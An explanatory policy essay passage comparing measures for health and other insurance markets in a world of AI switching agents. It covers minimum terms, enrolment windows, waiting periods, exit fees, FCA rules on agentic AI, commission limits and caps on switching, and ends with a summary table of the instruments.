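A minimum term discourages people from joining a plan for a single treatment, because they have to keep paying after they have had it. Suppose a better health plan costs $100 a month more than a basic one, and would save a woman $900 on a treatment she has planned. If she can join for one month, she gains $800. If she has to stay for twelve, she pays $1,200 to save $900, so she keeps the basic plan. Joining is worthwhile only if

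expected saving > extra monthly premium × months in the term

A saving of $3,000 would justify joining even with the twelve-month term, and only a term of more than 30 months would deter her. The twelve-month term still reduces the better plan's loss, because the plan collects $1,200 towards her extra claims instead of $100.

A minimum term does little to deter people with steady needs. A man who saves $150 a month on arthritis drugs under the better plan gains $50 a month after paying its higher premium, so he joins and stays whatever the term is. A minimum term therefore affects when people buy generous cover, but does much less to reduce ordinary adverse selection. In Handel's simulation, employees could change plans only once a year, and comprehensive cover still unravelled. A one-year term also preserves most of the benefit of competition. The 13.2% fall in California's premiums came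 from a model in which customers chose once a year.

An annual enrolment period combines a one-year term with a fixed starting date. If the woman learns in June that she needs the treatment, a twelve-month term alone lets her join in July, but an annual enrolment period makes her wait until January. The wait deters more opportunism, but it also gives some people a reason to postpone care. A fixed date also makes everyone's agent act in the same few weeks. If 15,000 customers with the same agent had twelve-month terms with start dates spread evenly over the year, only about 1,250 would be free to leave in any month.

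### People held in the wrong plan

Suppose a patient's doctor leaves her plan's network in February, and staying costs her $150 a month in extra travel and higher bills. If she can't switch plans until January, she loses about $1,500. A regulator could let people leave when a plan drops their doctor or raises its premium. Each exception would help people with good reasons to leave, but an agent would check every day whether its user qualified.

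A minimum term can also raise premiums. If 5% of an insurer's customers would leave over an extra dollar a month, its most profitable margin is $20 a month per customer. If the term prevents half of them from leaving, that margin doubles to $40. The obvious remedy is to make insurers guarantee the premium for the whole term, as ACA insurers do for the calendar year. Longer terms would still weaken competition, because under a two-year term a cheaper rival could compete for only about half of the market each year.

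### Two-year contracts

Longer terms may also reduce ordinary adverse selection, because people know less about their health two years ahead than one. Darmouni and Zeltzer (2017), in *Horizon Effects and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance Markets*, measured how quickly this knowledge fades, using the medical claims of 3.5 million people insured through large employers. Information available at the start predicted second-year costs only about 85% as well as first-year costs. Among older people in Medicare, the figure fell to 77% for the third year and 69% for the fourth.

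If we apply this roughly to the top-up policy, the healthiest customers expect claims of $400 in the first year and $520 in the second. At a premium of $1,200, they overpay by an average of $440 a year instead of $500. This small improvement could be enough to keep everyone in a pool that is close to a tipping point.

Darmouni and Zeltzer simulated a market with two plans, one paying 60% of costs and the other 90%. When contracts lasted two years instead of one, the share of people with the 90% plan rose by 12 to 19 percentage points, and the average person gained the equivalent of $600 to $900 a year. About a third of the effect came from insurers' pricing. The rest came from customers realising that their health was harder to predict over two years. Many people wouldn't work this out, but a good switching agent would, so agents could make long terms more effective.

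Healthy people who keep the basic plan can lose from the move to two-year contracts. Someone who falls ill in March of the first year has to wait 21 months to upgrade. Longer terms can even reduce demand for generous cover where the typical customer prefers the basic plan, as most ACA customers do. Darmouni and Zeltzer's estimates also depend heavily on their model, because American insurers offered only one-year contracts and there were no real two-year ones to study.

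### Medicare after monthly switching ended

The most useful evidence on an actual lock-in comes from Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. Until the end of 2005, members could leave a private plan in any month. A member could spend healthy years in a cheap plan with a narrow network, then return to traditional Medicare when he needed a particular surgeon. The plan kept the payments for the healthy years, and taxpayers covered the operation. Medicare restricted such moves to the first six months of the year in 2006, and to the first three months from 2007.

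Newhouse, Huang and Price (2012) concluded that this change and better risk adjustment together "largely succeeded" in reducing selection. Before the reforms, people who moved from traditional Medicare into private plans were healthier than those who stayed. Afterwards, the two groups became much more alike in predicted spending and death rates.

The two reforms came at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Risk adjustment seems the likelier cause of this improvement. A lock-in makes a private plan less attractive to people who expect to fall ill, so it should have made the people joining healthier, yet they became more like everyone else. Predicted spending may overstate the improvement, because Brown and colleagues found that new members' risk scores rose while their actual costs hardly changed. The narrower gap in deaths is stronger evidence that the improvement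 was real.

Sick members continued to leave private plans after the lock-in, even though it should have affected departures more directly. Riley found that those who returned to traditional Medicare in 2007 cost it $1,021 a month, against a predicted $798. The gap was smallest for plans with looser networks. *Service-level Selection* (Park, Basu and colleagues, 2017) found that the new risk adjustment formula made plans less likely to avoid expensive people, but also led more expensive members to leave. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* says that later growth in private plans has reopened the question of how well the reforms worked.

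When members leave a plan, it can be a sign of poor quality. GAO's *Medicare Advantage* suggests that people in poor health may leave because they had trouble with their care. In the last years when members could switch monthly, surveys asked more than 50,000 of them a year about 33 possible reasons for leaving, including problems with costs and benefits. *Voluntary Disenrollment From Medicare Advantage Plans* (2007), which analysed the surveys, treats the answers as signals of how well plans perform. A lock-in delays these signals and keeps patients in plans that serve them badly.

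Even Karen Ignagni, who led the insurers' trade association, supported suspending the lock-in because it put people off joining, the Commonwealth Fund reported. A minimum term can thus shrink a pool by deterring new members, since people unsure about a plan may be more willing to try it if they can leave.

A later change gives a cleaner test because it relaxed the lock-in for only one group of plans. Since 2012, members have been able to move into a plan with Medicare's top quality rating, five stars, at any time of year. *Open Enrollment Periods and Plan Choices* (Decarolis, Guglielmo and Luscombe, 2017) found that switches into five-star plans during the year rose by 7% to 16%.

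*Insurers' Response to Selection Risk* (Decarolis and Guglielmo, 2016) showed that five-star plans lowered both their premiums and the generosity of their cover, apparently to prepare for sicker newcomers. These changes made the plans more attractive to most people but less attractive to those in poor health. Enrolment grew and the plans' risk pools got no worse, but sick members had less generous cover to choose from. If agents moved many more people into plans during the year, insurers would have a stronger reason to cut benefits in the same way.

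Medicare members choose a plan each autumn and can correct a mistake by changing once more between January and March. Balkan, Shroff and Meyers (2025), in *Medicare Advantage Rapid Disenrollment Trends*, found that the share of new members who left in this second window rose from 4% to 12.2% between 2017 and 2022. Medicare extended the window in 2019, which may explain part of the rise. Among people who also had Medicaid, the public programme for those on low incomes, the share reached 20%. Without the second window, many of these people would have spent the rest of the year in a plan they wanted to leave.

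### Sickness funds in Germany and annual windows in the Netherlands

About nine in ten Germans belong to public sickness funds. From 2002, a member who chose a new fund had to stay for 18 months. In 2021 Germany shortened this term to 12 months and made the new fund, rather than the member, cancel the old membership. A fund that raises its supplementary contribution, the part of the price that differs between funds, must let members leave before the term ends.

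Germany could shorten the minimum term at little risk because there was little opportunistic switching to prevent. The law fixes nearly all of the benefits, so a patient gains almost nothing by joining another fund before an operation. Risk adjustment compensates funds for sicker members, so funds compete mostly on price. A worker who earns €48,000 and moves to a fund that charges one percentage point less saves €240 a year, and her employer saves the same. An agent could find that saving each year without changing her level of cover. The number of people who switched after 2021 doesn't isolate the effect of the shorter term, because the paperwork became easier at the same time and many funds later raised their contributions.

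Dutch residents can change health insurers once a year. Insurers announce new premiums by mid-November. Residents then have until the end of December to cancel and until the end of January to pick another insurer, with cover backdated to January 1. Everyone must buy the basic package, and insurers must accept all applicants. Fewer than one in ten people switch in a typical year.

Even with a one-year minimum term, people can still time their choice of deductible. Suppose a woman normally takes the extra €500 deductible for a discount of €232 a year. If she plans a knee operation for next year, she can drop the extra deductible for that year, losing the discount but saving €500, a net gain of €268. If her choice were binding for three years, she would give up €696 in discounts to save €500, so she would have less reason to switch. Croes and colleagues found that most Dutch people keep the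 same deductible out of habit, which limits such timing now. Agents would remove that protection, but a three-year commitment to a deductible would restore part of it and still let people change insurers.

### Waiting periods and surcharges for joining late

A waiting period can deter people whose bills are so large that a minimum term wouldn't. In Australia, private hospital insurers have to charge everyone the same for a given policy, but they can make new members wait up to 12 months before covering a pre-existing condition. The woman who would save $3,000 would have to pay the extra $100 a month for a year before the better plan covered any of her treatment, so she would gain nothing by joining if the treatment couldn't wait.

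The rule applies to a condition if the patient had signs or symptoms of it in the six months before joining or upgrading, even if nobody had diagnosed it. A doctor appointed by the insurer decides whether it applies. The wait is usually two months for other care, and also for psychiatric care, rehabilitation and palliative care even when the condition is pre-existing.

Members who have served their waiting period don't have to serve it again when they move to another insurer for the same level of cover. An agent can therefore look for a lower premium every month, but it can't upgrade its user's cover the day after a diagnosis. Minimum terms are less effective at separating price competition from opportunism.

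Waiting periods harm people who were uninsured or had weak cover when they became ill, regardless of why they lacked better cover. Australians can still get treatment in public hospitals while they wait. The law forbids a similar rule in the ACA marketplaces, where it could leave a patient without cover for cancer treatment. Agents might also get around waiting periods by noticing a slow change in a user's blood tests and upgrading the user's cover before symptoms appear.

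Australia also charges people more for hospital cover if they delay joining. The premium goes up by 2% for each year after age 30 that a person has gone without cover, so someone who first joins at 40 pays 20% more. The surcharge ends after ten years of continuous cover. When it began in 2000, the share of Australians with hospital cover jumped from about three in ten to more than four in ten. A 30% subsidy had started the year before, but most of the increase came just before the deadline for avoiding the surcharge. An agent that looked decades ahead would account for the surcharge and sign up a healthy 30-year-old, whereas one that looked only at the coming year would leave her uninsured.

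### Exit fees

An exit fee deters opportunism but still lets people leave. An $800 fee cancels what the woman with the $900 treatment gains by joining for a month. The patient whose doctor has left the network could pay the same fee to avoid a $1,500 loss, leaving her $700 better off than if she had to stay.

A fee can also stop healthy customers from leaving a community-rated pool. In the top-up example, the healthiest customers gain $500 by leaving, so a fee slightly above that keeps them in even if agents have removed every other obstacle to switching. But the fee doesn't attract new healthy customers, who would overpay by $500 from the start and have to pay the fee to leave. Each year's new members would therefore be sicker than the last, even though the existing members stayed.

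Insurers might also apply the fee selectively. An insurer that loses $3,000 a year on a woman with multiple sclerosis would want to waive the fee for her but charge a healthy member in full. A regulator would have to forbid such waivers and decide whether rivals may pay the fee for new customers, since rivals would be most eager to pay it for the healthiest.

The evidence on exit fees comes mostly from outside health insurance. Surrender charges on annuities clearly deter customers from leaving, and Ofgem's stabilisation charge based the cost of leaving on what the energy supplier stood to lose. Nobody seems to have tested a substantial exit fee in a community-rated health market.

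### Duties that UK rules already place on agents

Regulators could control the software that switches customers between insurers instead of changing the insurance contracts. In early 2026 the FCA planned no extra rules for AI and preferred to rely on existing frameworks, because the technology was changing fast. Banks wanted the same, and their trade body UK Finance (2025) had warned against introducing rules too soon.

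The most important of those frameworks, the Consumer Duty, requires authorised firms to offer fair value, communicate clearly and avoid causing foreseeable harm. It applies whether an employee or an AI system makes the decision. If an authorised firm's AI agent moved a family to a policy without flood cover because it cost £30 less, the firm might well have broken the duty.

The Duty applies only to authorised companies, so which AI companies it covers depends on which ones need authorisation. Parliament decides which activities are regulated. Hughes (2026) reports in *FCA weighs AI challenge as ChatGPT reshapes insurance distribution* that the FCA was considering in September whether to review the boundary of regulation. In July, the Mills review had given the FCA's board seven recommendations, one of which was to adapt that boundary.

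In November the FCA published its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that calling itself a technology provider doesn't exempt a company from authorisation. The company has to look at what its agent does, and giving financial advice or acting as an intermediary may require permission. An agent that starts outside the rules may come within them as it gains new functions. An agent's maker who earns commission by arranging insurance will probably need authorisation, while a person who runs their own software at home probably won't.

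Under the guidance, insurers and other firms should also prepare for customers' agents. A firm should be able to tell that it is dealing with an agent, find out what the customer has consented to and help the customer if something goes wrong. It should also consider what liability it takes on by accepting an agent's payment. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator called for clear limits on agents and gave examples of good and poor practice. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that guidance published in October had warned firms about depending too heavily on AI providers. That risk applies to switching too, because thousands of customers may rely on one company's model and be affected by the same mistakes.

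None of these duties protects the pool. An agent that serves its user perfectly would still move one of the healthiest top-up customers out of the policy, because she gains $500. A duty to the user can help the pool in one way, by making agents count the value of protection as well as the premium.

### Limits on commission

Paying brokers more for new policies than for renewals rewards unnecessary switching. If a broker earns $100 for a new customer and $50 for a renewal, persuading a customer to move brings in an extra $50 even if the customer gains nothing. Medicare reduces this incentive by limiting commissions for its private plans. A broker who moves a member between two plans of the same type generally gets the lower renewal rate, so the move earns no more than a renewal would.

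In 2018, Australia instead capped the commission on new life insurance policies and made advisers return some or all of it if the customer left within two years. This discourages advisers from replacing a policy every year, but it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about a better offer in month 20. It seems better to pay switching agents the same amount whether the customer stays or leaves.

These laws already apply to human intermediaries, and they could cover an agent's maker if regulators treat the maker as an intermediary. They wouldn't affect an agent whose user pays a flat subscription. The maker of such an agent has no financial reason to have it switch too often, though the agent may still do so if the maker advertises how much it saves.

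### Standards for identity and mandates

The October plan goes further than the guidance. The FCA intends to develop a framework that covers agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Its chief data officer announced the plan in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). The FCA plans to hold an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and technology providers before it writes detailed policy.

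According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills review envisaged two separate identity checks, one on the person who grants the authority and one on the agent that uses it.

A common format for mandates could record, for example, that an agent may switch its user's home insurance once a year, must keep flood cover and must ask before accepting a deductible above £500. An insurer could check the mandate before issuing a policy. Including an expiry date would prevent a problem seen in energy switching, where customers forgot they had signed up to a switching service. Regulators could use the same records to see how many customers share an agent and how often it moves them, which they would need to know to judge the risk of mass departures. In the United States, Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a registry of trusted agents, but it is not yet law.

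### Limits on how often agents may switch

A cap on switching frequency is so far only an idea, and the FCA expectations that Albu describes don't include one. The closest existing rule covers annuity sellers in most US states. Before recommending that a customer replace an annuity, they have to consider whether she has replaced one in the previous five years. They can still recommend a second replacement, but they have to justify it.

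A cap could limit each agent to one switch per contract per year. Unlike a minimum term, it would leave the customer free to switch by herself if her plan turned out badly. But she could easily evade the cap by using two agents, or by running software that fills in the forms as if she had typed them. A minimum term is part of the contract, so it works even if the insurer doesn't know whether the customer or an agent requested the switch.

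Regulators could instead make large agents spread out their switches. Suppose 15,000 drivers could each save $24 a month with a cheaper insurer. If their agent moves 500 a day for 30 days instead of all of them at once, the average driver waits about two weeks and misses out on roughly $12 in savings. The old insurer gets time to cut its price or adjust its plans. The same queue would be unfair to annuity customers during a run, because those at the end might get less money back. Nobody has tested either kind of limit on AI agents.

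### Matching the rules to the problems

Several of these measures work best together. For example, risk adjustment can reduce sorting between plans, while an annual enrollment window prevents people from joining just for a single operation.

| Instrument | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year term or annual window | Joining for a single treatment | Keeps people in bad plans and can delay care | Moderate; Medicare's lock-in coincided with better risk adjustment |
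| Term of two years or more | Choosing cover by next year's expected claims | People who fall ill can't upgrade; weaker competition | Weak; simulation only |
| Waiting period for existing conditions | Joining or upgrading after a diagnosis | Sick newcomers lack cover for a time | Limited; long use in Australia, where public hospitals reduce the harm |
| Surcharge for joining late | Staying uninsured while healthy | Penalises late joiners whatever their reasons | Moderate; cover jumped in Australia in 2000 |
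| Fixed exit fee | Healthy customers leaving; early surrenders | Discourages joining; rivals can pay it | Good for annuities, absent for community-rated health |
| Charge tied to the firm's loss | Departures after interest rates or wholesale prices change | Less competition when prices fall | Weak; simulation for annuities, little switching to observe in energy |
| Risk adjustment | Sorting by risk between plans | Misses some predictable costs; rewards extra diagnoses | Strong, though it can't replace people who drop cover |
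| Payment that moves with the customer | Reclassification risk for people who switch | High early premiums; disputes over the amount | Weak; mostly theory |
| Ban on price walking | Higher prices for people who stay | New customers lose discounts | Moderate; no unaffected insurers to compare |
| Duty to the user | Agents that choose badly or favour insurers | May increase sorting by risk | Untested for switching agents |
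| Limits on commission | Unnecessary switches | Can weaken the incentive to find better offers | Indirect; rules for human intermediaries |
| Identity and mandate standards | Switches the customer didn't authorise | Extra checks and delay | Indirect; confirmed complaints fell after CMS tightened its rules |
| Caps or queues for agents | Mass departures and needless churn | Delayed savings; easy to evade | None |
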